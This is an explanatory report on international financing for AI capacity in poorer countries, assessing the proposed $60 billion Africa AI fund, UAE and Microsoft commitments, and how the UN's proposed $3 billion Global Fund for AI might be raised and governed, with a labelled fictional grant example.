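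Leaders meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, called for a $60 billion Africa AI fund on 4 April 2025, in a text reproduced as AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wanted it to combine public, private and philanthropic money, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* reports that one speaker at the summit called the $60 billion an ambition. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* notes that the declaration set no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable for raising the capital. A Moroccan official found it hopeful that somebody had at least costed the fund.

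A web search and a news search in December 2026 found no report of anyone paying into the $60 billion fund announced in Kigali twenty months earlier. The searches could easily have missed a small contribution, or one that only a local newspaper covered. But raising even one per cent of the target, $600 million, would probably have made international news.

Other African proposals followed. The East African Community, a regional bloc, adopted a declaration committing its members to set up an AI fund that mixes public and private money, iAfrica reported. In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund for AI and other frontier technology, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Searches found no donor for either fund, and both would compete with the Kigali fund for the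 same contributors.

### Governments

The largest government commitment the searches confirmed was the UAE's $1 billion "AI for Development" initiative, which Abu Dhabi's crown prince announced at the G20 summit in South Africa in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi speech. The money is to "support and finance" AI projects in African countries, especially in education, agriculture and infrastructure, according to the press release *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative to advance digital infrastructure* (PR Newswire, 2025).

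The UAE did not say how much of the money it would give and how much it would lend, or over what period it would spend it. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office runs the initiative together with the UAE's foreign aid agency. Export-finance offices normally lend to foreign buyers of their own country's products, and the office's chairman said he wanted to "empower UAE enterprises" to carry out the projects. A good part of the $1 billion may therefore be loans that African governments spend on Emirati suppliers. These loans could still pay for useful systems, but countries too poor to borrow would gain little.

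A year later, the initiative was still at the presentation stage. The exports office held an event in Abu Dhabi on 18 November 2026 to publicise it, حماد (2026) reported in *أبوظبي تستعرض مبادرة بمليار دولار لدعم الذكاء الاصطناعي في إفريقيا* for CNN's Arabic business site. The searches found no list of projects the office had financed by then.

Italy and the other members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, have worked mainly through the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP runs from Rome and which concentrates on Africa. The hub opened in June 2025 with 25 partnerships between companies and African organisations, UNDP (2025) reported. The most concrete related contribution is a gift of computing power, which the organisers of the Nairobi forum announced in February 2026. The Italian supercomputing consortium Cineca, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft are to provide 1.5 million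 hours on graphics processors to 130 African innovators. That averages about 11,500 hours each, equivalent to running one processor continuously for 16 months. This is enough for a small team to adapt an existing model, but not to train a leading one. If renting a processor cost as much as $5 an hour, the gift would be worth $7.5 million.

The European Union's 2025 plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, far more than any of these sums, is meant for AI in Europe. The searches did not cover Chinese aid for AI, the World Bank's lending or most national aid agencies. Some of these donors may well have spent more than the UAE. The UN Secretary-General noted in his 2025 financing report that governments and multilateral development banks were already paying for AI projects in developing countries.

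### Microsoft's $50 billion

Microsoft announced at the New Delhi summit that it was "on pace to invest" $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring AI to countries in the global South (Smith and Crampton, 2026, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*). In its previous fiscal year, the company had put more than $8 billion into data centres serving those countries and more than $2 billion into programmes for schools, non-profit organisations and AI skills. Five more years at that rate would come to about $50 billion, so the figure may require no increase in spending, although Microsoft did not explain its calculation.

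The data centres are a commercial investment, so customers have to pay to use them. They can still help a country by letting local businesses and ministries rent computing power closer to home. India, a large market, accounts for 35 per cent of the $50 billion. The total includes $17.5 billion that Microsoft had promised India two months earlier, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft to invest $50 bn on AI infra in Global South* (2026).

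The $2 billion for schools, charities and training is closer to what the UN wants to finance. It came to two-thirds of Guterres's target in a single year. However, it combines cash grants with donated technology, training courses and "below-market product discounts", and Microsoft did not give separate figures. A discount costs the company less than its stated value and may win a long-term customer. India is prominent in this work too. Microsoft trained 5.6 million people there in 2025, and it launched a programme in New Delhi for two million Indian teachers.

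Microsoft and its partners have also extended internet access to 117 million people in Africa, towards a goal of 250 million across the global South. People without a connection can use hardly any of the AI tools that other donors are paying for.

### The sums side by side

The table groups the commitments by type of funding. Its rows overlap, so adding them would not give a meaningful total. Microsoft's $50 billion probably includes its yearly spending from mid-2025, and the Gates Foundation takes part in several programmes.

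| Donor or scheme | Sum | Period | Recipients |
|---|---:|---|---|
| **Grants and gifts, including help in kind** | | | |
| Gates Foundation | at least $1 billion | two years from September 2026 | partners working in poorer countries and the US |
| Anthropic and Gates Foundation | $200 million, about half in kind | four years | health, education and economic programmes |
| OpenAI and Gates Foundation | up to $50 million, partly in kind | to 2028 | clinics in Africa |
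| Microsoft's school, charity and skills programmes | over $2 billion, including discounts | one fiscal year | global South |
| Cineca, Amazon and Microsoft | 1.5 million processor hours | not announced | 130 African innovators |
| **Government finance on unpublished terms** | | | |
| UAE, AI for Development | $1 billion | not announced | mainly African countries |
| **Company investment** | | | |
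| Microsoft's data centres | over $8 billion | one fiscal year | global South |
| Microsoft's overall plan, including some gifts | $50 billion | to 2030 | global South, with $17.5 billion for India |
| **Targets still to be raised** | | | |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | up to $10 billion | about ten years | Africa, starting with five countries |
| Africa AI fund | $60 billion | no timetable | Africa |

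The commitments in the first group total several billion dollars, much of it in kind. The largest figures are from companies seeking a return and from organisers still looking for donors.

### Would this money do the UN fund's job?

In his 2025 financing report, Guterres sorted countries into five levels of AI capacity, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). Most tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few trained people, little usable data and no national AI strategy. The UN fund would concentrate on these countries and some in tier 1, the "AI experimenters". It would help each reach what the report calls a minimum irreducible AI capacity, which is the least it needs in skills, computing power, data, models, strategy and international cooperation to begin.

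Guterres's reason for starting there was that risk-adjusted returns on capital in these countries are often too low to attract enough private money. He thought the most realistic start was probably a modest amount of local computing power, supplemented by rented cloud services and paid for by taxes, philanthropy or aid. By this reasoning, Microsoft's data centres and any scheme that relies on investors' capital will reach the poorest countries last. The AI 10 Billion Initiative might do better, because its partners plan to prepare projects that investors would otherwise ignore, but those projects would still need financing.

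The gifts cover the skills part of the minimum best, through Microsoft's courses and the training of health workers in Rwanda. Data come next, with about $100 million from the Gates Foundation. Computing power for the poorest countries gets much less. The Gates Foundation's split includes nothing for it, and the only sizeable gift the searches found is the 1.5 million processor hours. Hardly any money goes to strategies, although 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy in 2024, according to the financing report. The UN's Blueprint can guide them in writing one.

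The UN fund would also differ from these donors by letting governments set the priorities, though it would start more slowly. The Gates Foundation mostly pays for tools that do a particular job, such as checking a diagnosis. Such a tool could help a clinic in Rwanda treat its patients better, perhaps before a national computing centre would make any difference. But if the foundation later stopped funding it, the country might lack the engineers or machines to maintain the tool or build its own. Anthropic's credits pose a similar problem, since recipients can spend them only on Claude and will have to pay for further use themselves once the credits run out.

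The existing programmes would deliver part of what Guterres wanted, particularly for health workers, teachers and speakers of neglected languages, but none covers all of it for a country at tier 0.

### The 48 countries outside Africa

The UN treats 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed countries, are landlocked, or are small islands. In the financing report, Guterres found that even if the $60 billion fund covered all 54 African countries, recent announcements would not necessarily reach 48 vulnerable states in other regions, 10 of which were among the least developed. He based this on announcements available by mid-2025, so later commitments could have reached some of these states.

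Most of the efforts described here are limited to Africa, so they cannot have paid for AI in developing countries elsewhere. They include the AI 10 Billion Initiative, the gift of processor hours, LINGUA Africa, and the East African and Adesina proposals. The clinics programme has also named only African locations so far.

The UAE's $1 billion AI initiative might help developing countries. At its launch it was "dedicated to African countries", and Kenya's Standard newspaper described it in the same way (Njaaga, in *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa*). By November 2026 its organisers described it as being for developing countries, with a special focus on Africa. They may have opened it to other regions or just used looser wording. The searches found no project or recipient outside Africa.

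The Gates Foundation's partners already give farmers advice in local languages in South Asia as well as sub-Saharan Africa, according to the foundation's *AI for good*, and it supports a researcher in Pakistan who is building an AI tool for maternal care. The UN's list of vulnerable states includes Nepal, Bangladesh and the Maldives but not India or Pakistan, and the foundation did not mention those three when it announced the $1 billion. Its language funding could pay for data in Haitian Creole or Pacific island languages if it chooses partners there.

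Microsoft has the widest stated reach, with new infrastructure listed in India, Mexico, Africa, South America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Some of those regions include vulnerable states such as Bolivia, Laos and Yemen, but the only countries Microsoft names are India and Mexico. The list omits the Caribbean and the Pacific, where small islands have too few customers to justify a large data centre.

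The searches found no donor that had publicly committed money to any of these 48 states by name. Some help reaches them in other ways. The financing report describes a health network in Nepal that trained community workers in AI-assisted diagnosis and used donated equipment. The ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners, offers courses on an open platform, so people on a Pacific island can take them if their internet connection is good enough.

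## Why $3 billion, and where was it to come from?

The $3 billion that UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for in New Delhi is the top of the range in his 2025 financing report. He wrote in paragraph 40 that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0, the lowest of his five levels of AI capacity, to tier 1 in two to four years. He did not show how he calculated the range. He expected governments and foundations to provide most of the money, and he listed several less common sources, including donations from technology platforms and debt relief. Searches up to early December 2026 found no sign that he had chosen among them.

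### Which countries the money was for

Guterres used the tiers to work out what kind of finance a country could realistically get.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Likely finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, very few experts, usually no AI strategy | Taxes, philanthropy or aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, early trials in health, education and farming | Mostly the same |
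| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups | Development-bank loans mixed with grants and some private money |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Stable power, advanced cloud services, AI in wide use | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4, "AI developers" | The means to train large models at home | Mainly private investors and lenders |

He did not list the countries in each tier, but he expected tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of states that the UN treats as vulnerable.

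To leave tier 0, a country needs the minimum irreducible AI capacity. For models, this means only being able to reuse those that others have trained. Guterres wanted each country to set up a national AI centre to manage the shared machines, find out what ministries and industries need, and lead the training. A country with this minimum capacity could try out AI in its public services and write better-informed laws, but it could not build a large model from scratch.

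Private investors rarely pay for this first step. A data centre in a tier 0 country may need its own generators and would have few customers. *Financing the AI Triad*, a University of Oxford study by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that the first stage of building AI capacity offers "limited commercial incentives" and needs patient, low-risk capital, including loans to governments as well as grants.

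Guterres proposed a temporary fund because he expected that a country, once it reached tier 1, would qualify more easily for development finance and start to want new infrastructure that others could pay for. But he also wrote that countries in tier 1 find it "extremely challenging" to borrow from private investors, and that companies there give AI little support. Many countries would therefore still need grants or cheap loans after the fund had helped them reach tier 1.

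### Where the range came from

Guterres did not give a cost per country or say how many countries the money would cover. His office published five reference documents with the report, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists their titles on its *Publications* page. The documents cover the consultations, the pathways from tier to tier, the UN's existing activities, recent funding announcements, and case studies of innovative finance. None of the titles mentions a budget or costing, although the document on pathways might contain one.

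Guterres's range may have come from an older estimate. In a 2024 UN report, the organization's expert advisers put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, though not in the chapter on the fund. Over three years, the midpoint of Guterres's two-to-four-year period, that comes to between $1.05 billion and $3 billion, almost exactly his range. He did not say he had calculated it this way, so the match could be a coincidence.

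If he did use the older figures, they were a weak basis for his proposal. The advisers called them "indicative" and did not break them down into machines, salaries and training. They noted only that the amount was less than one per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, which suggests that it is affordable but doesn't show that it is the right amount. They also counted gifts in kind from companies, while Guterres proposed a separate scheme to match such gifts with countries that need them. Raising the whole amount in cash would be harder.

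Better figures might not have been available. Velasco and colleagues know of no published research that systematically examines which ways of financing AI succeed in poor countries. AI became a development priority only recently, so few projects have run long enough to compare.

### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres expected the minimum capacity to be "of similar scale" across countries, so an equal split gives a rough idea of what each might receive. Among the 92 vulnerable states, $3 billion would come to about $33 million each, or $8 million a year over four years. If the fund raised only $1 billion, each would get about $11 million, or less than $3 million a year.

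Guterres planned to start with only some of the 92 countries, and he did not propose equal shares. The 92 include a few that don't need the fund's help, such as Singapore, which the UN counts as a small island developing state. If the fund began with 40 countries, an equal split of the $3 billion would give each $75 million.

Few governments have published what a small national AI programme costs. The closest example the searches found is Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, which is to spread AI tools in health care, agriculture and education. The government and the Gates Foundation announced $7.5 million for it, according to Velasco and colleagues. An $8 million yearly share would cover roughly one programme of that size every year, and the whole $33 million would cover four. The $33 million is also nearly as much as the $37 million that Google promised to support AI across Africa. For most tier 0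 countries, the share would be a big increase on what they have.

Computing power would use up the money faster. A country that spent a quarter of its yearly share, $2 million, on renting graphics processors at $5 an hour would get 400,000 hours, enough to keep about 45 processors running all year. Several university teams could use them to adapt existing models to local languages. But one company in the global South spent $70 million on a single run to train a language model from scratch, more than twice a country's entire share.

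The bigger problem is electricity. Guterres included a sufficient energy supply and stable internet connections in the basic infrastructure every country needs, but $8 million a year cannot repair a national power grid. The fund's target makes sense only if governments and development banks pay for most of that infrastructure separately, or if countries rent computing power from data centres abroad.

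Equal shares would also suit some countries much better than others. A share of $8 million a year is about six cents per person in Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million people, and about $800 per person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000. Neighbouring small states could save money by sharing machines, and participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua.

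### Grants from governments and foundations

Guterres wanted voluntary grants to be the "backbone" of the fund. Grants are the simplest source and have the best record of producing large sums. The health fund known as "the Global Fund" has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, he noted, which is close to $3 billion a year. It gets most of its money from governments, so donors can support a pooled fund of the size he wanted when they care enough about its purpose.

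The UN's pooled funds are usually much smaller. Its Joint SDG Fund, which supports work on all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023, according to the advisers' report that the UN published. To reach $3 billion in four years, the AI fund would need $750 million a year, 13 times that amount. Companies gave the Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 between 2017 and 2024.

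Current AI is a closer comparison in subject. Governments, foundations and technology companies launched this partnership at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It started with $400 million for open data sets, software and infrastructure, Velasco and colleagues report. So a pooled AI fund can attract hundreds of millions of dollars, though Current AI's backers set it up outside the UN and did not reserve its money for the poorest countries.

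If 20 governments each gave $25 million a year for four years, they would supply $2 billion of the $3 billion, and foundations or other donors would still have to provide the rest. By the end of 2025, no government had given the UN's existing digital fund more than about $1.1 million in total.

### A small share of technology transactions

Guterres's most original suggestion was that a group of large technology platforms donate, for example, 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". On a $100 purchase, that would be one to five cents. He thought customers and shareholders would hardly notice.

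The percentages are so small that the platforms would need an enormous volume of transactions to fill the fund:

| Rate | Transactions needed for $1 billion | Transactions needed for $3 billion | Yearly volume for $3 billion over four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $30 trillion | $7.5 trillion |
| 0.05% | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

At 0.01 per cent, raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion in transactions, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. The higher rate of 0.05 per cent looks more feasible. If the platforms counted all their revenue as relevant transactions, a company with annual revenue of $300 billion would donate $150 million a year at that rate, and five companies of that size could fill the fund in four years. At 0.01 per cent, it would take 25 such companies to do the same, and there are not that many technology companies of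 that size.

Guterres did not say which transactions would count, and much depends on this. Online shopping, app purchases, advertising and cloud computing bills could all qualify. A platform that sells other companies' goods handles far more money than it keeps, so it would probably prefer to donate a share of its own revenue. He also did not say who would organise the group and check its figures. A web search in December 2026 found no company that had agreed to contribute in this way.

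#### The airline ticket precedent

To show that small charges can add up, Guterres cited Unitaid, an international agency that works against HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. He said its "successful airline ticket charge" had generated over $2.5 billion since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year. At that rate, an AI contribution would take about 23 years to raise $3 billion.

The comparison also has a legal problem, because the ticket charge is a tax that governments collect before passing some of the proceeds to Unitaid. In France, which Unitaid praised for its leading role, parliament sets the rates in the annual budget law. Service-Public.fr's *Airline tickets* (2025), a government guide for travellers, lists the rates from March 2025 for flights within France and Europe as €7.40 in economy and €30 in business class.

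France also gave some of the money to recipients other than Unitaid. According to Leading Group's *airline ticket levy information sheet* (2023), the levy raised between €162 million and €175 million a year in its early period. By the end of August 2012, it had provided €716 million for Unitaid, €125 million for vaccine bonds and €60 million for the health fund. France later used a financial transaction tax for similar purposes, according to Friends of the Global Fund Europe's *Global Solidarity Levies in Real Life* (2025).

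A tax has two advantages over a donation. Every airline on a route has to charge it, so none loses customers to a rival that refuses. It also continues when profits are low, until lawmakers change it. A technology company that donates gives up money that its competitors keep, and its next chief executive can stop the payments. This is presumably why Guterres wanted a group of companies to act together.

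Governments can also raise a tax quickly. France's increase in its air ticket tax in March 2025 added €850 million a year, according to *Initial feedback on the increase in TSBA for March 2025* (2025), a study by DGAC, the country's civil aviation authority. That is a little under $1 billion, nearly a third of the AI fund's target. However, a higher ticket tax does not guarantee more aid, since parliament can spend the revenue at home. The authority also linked the increase to a decline in the competitiveness of French air transport.

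Airlines have fought wider use of such taxes. In 2025, a group of governments that promotes international levies recommended that countries tax premium flyers, citing an estimate that this could raise €78 billion a year. The airlines' trade association replied that this was about three times the industry's worldwide profit of $32.4 billion (IATA, 2025). The AI contribution would be far smaller, but the dispute shows why companies might be reluctant to start paying, for fear that a small voluntary percentage will become a larger compulsory one.

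Guterres proposed a donation because member states had asked him for voluntary options, and the UN has no power to tax companies anyway. But a government could tax large technology platforms and donate the revenue to the AI fund, just as France taxes airline tickets and chooses to give the proceeds to Unitaid. The tax would be compulsory for the companies, as France's is for airlines and passengers, but the government's donation would still be voluntary. Guterres did not propose this in the 2025 financing report.

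### Donations from cryptocurrency exchanges

Guterres also suggested small voluntary contributions from digital asset exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrencies, and from other services that use blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. He did not propose a rate or estimate how much the contributions might raise. He approached this industry because many blockchains, like AI, use a lot of computing power. That connection is weak, since an exchange mostly matches buyers with sellers and has no special duty to pay for computers in poor countries.

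Income from this source would rise and fall with trading, so a fund that must pay engineers' salaries for several years could not safely rely on it. The Adaptation Fund, for example, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, began with a two per cent levy on the proceeds of projects that earned carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. When the market for those credits collapsed, the fund had to turn to governments for voluntary contributions, according to *Workshop on Innovative Resource Mobilization Strategies for International Organizations* (2026), a note from the UN University's Centre for Policy Research. The fund now expects a five per cent share from a newer carbon market.

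### Loans from development banks

The World Bank and similar institutions could lend money for projects alongside the fund's grants. Guterres expected this to stretch the donors' money. For example, a $10 million grant might pay for training and a national AI centre while a bank lends $20 million for a data centre.

These banks have spent the past decade financing broadband, data centres and digital identity systems in poorer countries, according to NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs*. They have far less experience of deploying AI on a large scale. Guterres noted that they were already paying for some AI projects, so part of the lending would probably happen without a new fund.

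A loan lets a country spend more now, but its taxpayers have to pay it back. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an article for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) warns that public debt is already high in much of the developing world. Governments there have little room for costly AI policies and often measure the full cost badly. Grigorian would rather they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI. This is also an argument for spending the fund's grants on skills before hardware.

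Because the loans would go to the recipient countries, they would not count towards the $3 billion unless a bank also gave the fund a grant.

### Bonds backed by future pledges

Guterres also proposed AI development bonds, which would let the fund spend donors' future contributions straight away. He took the idea from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for the vaccine alliance Gavi. United Nations University (2026) calls this an "aid securitization model", meaning it turns promised aid into bonds that investors can buy.

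Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, acting as the facility's treasurer, sells bonds backed by those pledges and passes the proceeds to Gavi. The donors' payments then go to the bondholders as they arrive. According to Guterres, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the facility's first five years.

Bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to provide all of it, plus interest. Suppose governments promised $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted a return of four per cent. The bonds would raise about $811 million at once, and the remaining $189 million would pay the interest. To raise $3 billion on the same terms, governments would have to promise about $370 million a year for ten years, or $3.7 billion in all.

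Paying early for vaccines makes sense because a vaccinated child is protected for years. Computing equipment loses its value much faster. Processors a country buys in the first year would probably be out of date long before donors finished paying for them. Guterres thought bonds would suit data centres and other large projects, but the poorest countries were to start with a small amount of computing power and rented cloud services. Bonds seem better suited to these countries' longer-lasting needs, such as university departments and power supplies.

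Investors will also want proof that donors will pay. France used part of its ticket tax to meet its obligations to the vaccine facility, so a dependable tax supported the bonds. The AI fund had neither a dedicated tax nor a signed pledge to borrow against.

### Debt relief in exchange for AI spending

Under what Guterres called "debt-for-AI capacity swaps", a creditor government would cancel some or all of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. The agreement could set targets, such as training a certain number of specialists or adopting a national strategy by a given date. Several creditors could also act together.

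The benefit of a debt swap depends on whether the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If a government owes $5 million a year and is paying it, a swap lets it spend that money on its own universities instead of sending it abroad. If it had already stopped paying, cancelling the debt frees no cash, and the government must find the AI money in a budget that is already short. Even a government that was paying cannot use the savings for hospitals or schools, which may be more urgent.

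Debt swaps would help only countries that owe money to a government willing to agree to one. They would not put any money into the Global Fund for AI, because the debtor country would do the spending. They could build the same kind of capacity as the fund, but the UN would have to count them separately from contributions to the $3 billion.

Guterres made two further suggestions for a later stage. Donors could use grants to reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies. International institutions could buy sound AI loans from local banks, package them for investors, and ask the banks to lend more in return. Both depend on businesses earning enough to repay their backers, and he accepted that they would probably work only after a country had secured its minimum AI capacity.

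## Who would run the fund and decide on grants?

By early December 2026, the UN had not named anyone to run the Global Fund for AI. The most detailed plan is in UN Secretary-General Guterres's 2025 financing report. He gave the General Assembly an option in which an administrator would manage the money, a steering committee of donors, UN organisations and recipients would guide spending, and independent experts would assess projects. He left open several rules that would determine who has the final say, including how the committee would vote.

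Global Issues reported that in July 2026 he was still promising recommendations for the fund, and searches in December found none. His eventual recommendations may differ from the 2025 plan.

### The proposed structure

Guterres used the UN's multi-partner trust funds as his starting point. These funds pool donors' money in one account, which saves work for donors and recipients. If ten donors ran separate programmes, each would need staff to read proposals and check spending, and a small ministry might have to write ten sets of reports.

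He divided the work among four bodies:

- An administrative agent would look after the fund, which in UN trust funds mainly means receiving money, paying it out and accounting for it.
- A steering committee would guide operational decisions. Its members would be donors, UN organisations and other interested groups, including representatives of the recipients.
- Independent technical panels would assess investments, both within a field such as health and across fields.
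- An advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment.

Under Guterres's proposal, investment decisions would be "subject to" the technical panels. He may have meant that the panels could block a project, or only that the committee must hear them before it decides. If the panels can only advise, a large donor could press the committee to approve a weak project in a country the donor favours.

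The advisory group looks like a substitute for a seat on the committee. A government that gave $1 million might be able to comment on the fund's plans but not vote on them. Guterres did not say how much a donor would have to give to join the committee.

He wanted the fund to publish its contributions and decisions, and a yearly report on how countries' AI capacity and use had changed and how this had affected their development. But he wanted the financial reports to show spending only "in the aggregate". Outsiders might therefore learn that the fund had paid for a computing centre in a particular country but not what it cost, unless the published decisions included the amounts.

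The fund was to pay out quickly and close once it had met its goals. Guterres did not set a closing date, but he gave two to four years as the time a first group of countries would need to move up from tier 0, the lowest level of AI capacity. If a second group started only when the first had finished, the fund could run for eight years.

### The health fund as a model

Guterres took several ideas from the health fund, which has worked in more than 100 countries since 2002.

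| Feature | Health fund | Proposed AI version |
|---|---|---|
| National planning | Groups within each country design and carry out programmes through a "country coordinating mechanism" | A similar body writes a national AI capacity plan with the authorities |
| Payment | Depends on meeting set targets and using the money properly | Depends on reaching set milestones |
| Board | Donor and recipient governments, non-governmental organisations, companies, foundations and affected communities | A mixed board with "balanced representation" |
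| Review of proposals | Independent experts in health, development and finance | Independent experts, including some in AI |
| Oversight | Monitoring on the ground and an independent inspector general | Published measures of performance |

The country coordinating mechanism is a national committee that brings together the people a programme affects. For AI, it might include several ministries, universities, local companies and patients' or farmers' groups. A plan they have all discussed is more likely to survive a change of minister than one from a single department. The committee also makes it harder for the fund's staff abroad to decide for a country what it needs.

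Guterres did not include an inspector general among his adaptations. A fund inside the UN would probably come under the UN's own auditors, but he did not say whether they would be enough. Donors are likely to ask, because computing equipment is expensive and easy to resell.

The health fund is also a separate institution with its own board and executive director, while a UN trust fund can rely on an existing UN office to handle the money. Guterres proposed a steering committee in one part of his report and a board in another, without explaining whether they were the same body. A separate organisation could hire its own AI specialists, but the time and money needed to set it up make it a poor fit for a temporary fund.

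### An invented application

The following country and its figures are fictional. They illustrate how an application might work under Guterres's proposals.

A landlocked country of six million people has no AI strategy, one university that teaches computer science, and power cuts on most days. Its government sets up a coordinating committee with three ministries, the university, a telephone company and a farmers' association. After eight months, the committee agrees on a plan for a national AI centre, courses for officials and teachers, and a telephone service that gives farmers advice in two local languages.

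Guterres wanted a body of this kind to prepare the plan, but he did not say who would choose its members or pay for its work. The poorest countries could fall behind at this stage because they need skilled staff to write a good plan before they receive any money for such staff. The UN's online Blueprint for national AI strategies could guide them, but they would still need people to write the plan.

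The committee asks the fund for $30 million over four years: $8 million for the centre, $9 million for courses, $5 million for language data and $8 million for computing power. Guterres expected proposals to contain goals, activities and a budget like this one. He did not say whether a university or a charity could apply without its government.

An independent panel reads the proposal. Its engineers point out that the centre's processors would stand idle during power cuts, and advise the country to rent computing power abroad for the first two years. An agriculture expert asks who will keep the farming advice up to date. The country revises its plan and the steering committee approves it. In the 2025 report, Guterres did not provide for a right to revise or appeal, or say whether a country's representative could vote on that country's application.

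The administrator could pay grants directly to recipients outside the UN or send the money through a UN agency. Guterres noted as a weakness that the UN's existing pooled funds do not always pay governments and other outside bodies directly, so he presumably wanted the AI fund to do so. Paying a government directly would give the country more control, but the fund would first have to check that the finance ministry could account for the money. A UN agency would probably charge for its work and might hire foreign consultants.

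The country is supposed to have adopted a strategy and hired ten people for the centre by the end of the first year. By the end of the second, it should have trained 150 officials and collected 1,000 hours of speech recordings, and by the end of the third, 20,000 farmers should be using the telephone service. Independent evaluators follow the work as it happens. They can easily count the callers, but showing that the service improved harvests is much harder because rain and fertiliser prices also change from year to year. Guterres did not say who would hire the evaluators or what the fund would do after a bad report.

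When the grant ends after four years, the centre still has to pay for salaries and computing power. Guterres expected countries at this stage to have better access to development finance. This government might get a loan for new equipment but would probably have to pay staff from its own budget.

### What if a country misses its targets?

Guterres recommended two ways of paying grants. Ordinary grants, which fund the activities in an approved proposal, would give tier 0 countries predictable income so they could plan ahead. Payment by results would release money only when a country reached agreed targets. He thought this would make recipients more accountable and encourage efficiency and innovation. He also thought it particularly suited to national strategies and to strengthening institutions, which are among the things tier 0 countries most need. He did not explain how the fund would choose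 between the two methods for those countries.

The choice could make a big difference to the fictional country. With an ordinary grant, it might receive $7.5 million at the start of each year. With payment by results, it might receive $6 million at the start and $8 million after meeting each of three yearly targets. Suppose two engineers leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and the centre meets its first target six months late. At the start of the second year, the country would have received $15 million under the ordinary grant. Under payment by results, it would have received only $6 million and would have to wait another six months for the money it needed to replace the engineers. If it let more staff go in the meantime, it would probably miss the next target too.

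Payment by results can deny a country money because the country lacks the capacity the money was meant to build. This approach works best where a government already has competent staff and some savings, and few tier 0 governments have much of either. The fund could also favour countries that would have made good progress without it.

Ordinary grants carry the opposite risk, because the fund could keep paying for a centre that trains nobody. Donors would want some way to stop this. Guterres cited the health fund's payment rules as an example, but offered no study showing how much they had improved its results.

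#### Choosing what to measure

AI capacity is harder to measure than the number of patients a health programme treats, and the figures that are easiest to collect can mislead. The UN's summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* warns that "compute, models and training numbers tell only part of the story". Countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. If a government received money for each person trained, it could meet its target with one-day courses that produced no competent engineers.

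The panel's experts also found that countries can build AI capacity in more than one way, and that health and farming tools designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits. A standard checklist could therefore lead a country to buy processors when a good crop-disease tool would help it more. A language test might be a more useful target. According to the summary, a test developed with help from native speakers lets a country see how well AI systems work in its own languages and conditions. The fund could pay first for the test and later for measured improvement on it.

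An AI fund could base a compromise on the health fund's two conditions. It could stop payments at once if money disappeared, but respond to an honest failure with technical help and a new deadline. It could also give a country ordinary grants until the country had a strategy and a working centre, then switch to payment by results. This would be fairer to the weakest countries, though the second stage might be short. A country that took 18 months to put its strategy into effect would have used more than a third of a four-year grant.

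### A platform for other donors

Guterres also wanted a platform where donors could coordinate their work on AI in developing countries. He expected much of the money to stay outside the UN fund, however large it became, and worried that donors would duplicate each other's work, compete for projects and pay for trials that nobody expanded. He pointed to the problems that having many separate green and climate funds had caused.

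The platform would not give out money, and each donor would keep control of its own decisions. Major donors could meet every three months to share their plans. Staff could keep a list of projects ready for funding, help governments describe their needs, and find donors to share the cost of projects too large for one donor. The platform could also develop common measures of success, assess projects and publish a yearly report on AI capacity building.

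Such meetings could be useful even without a UN fund. For example, the Gates Foundation and the UAE both plan to pay for AI in African farming, and could use them to avoid collecting the same data twice. The platform could also show donors that few of them were working in the Caribbean or the Pacific, though it could not require them to work there.

Guterres saw foundations as promising partners for the platform and wrote that donor interest was growing, though he named no donors. He did not estimate the platform's cost or choose an organisation to run it. If the same UN office ran both the platform and the fund, it might have to judge other donors' projects while competing with them for contributions. Separate management would help avoid this conflict.

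### Matching gifts with needs

The other companion scheme would match countries with help in kind, such as computing time, courses and data. Under Guterres's proposal, companies could provide services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

Countries would have to request the help, which should prevent companies from sending whatever they had to spare. The help would also have to fit a country's national AI strategy. Most tier 0 countries have no strategy, so they might need help writing one before they could use the scheme. Guterres proposed no rule to stop computing credits from tying a country to one supplier.

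His examples show how much gifts in kind can differ. UK Biobank, a British medical database, gives 30,000 researchers around the world access to health data while protecting patients' privacy. Once the data are prepared, another researcher can use them at little extra cost. Computing time is harder to share because two teams can't use the same processor at once.

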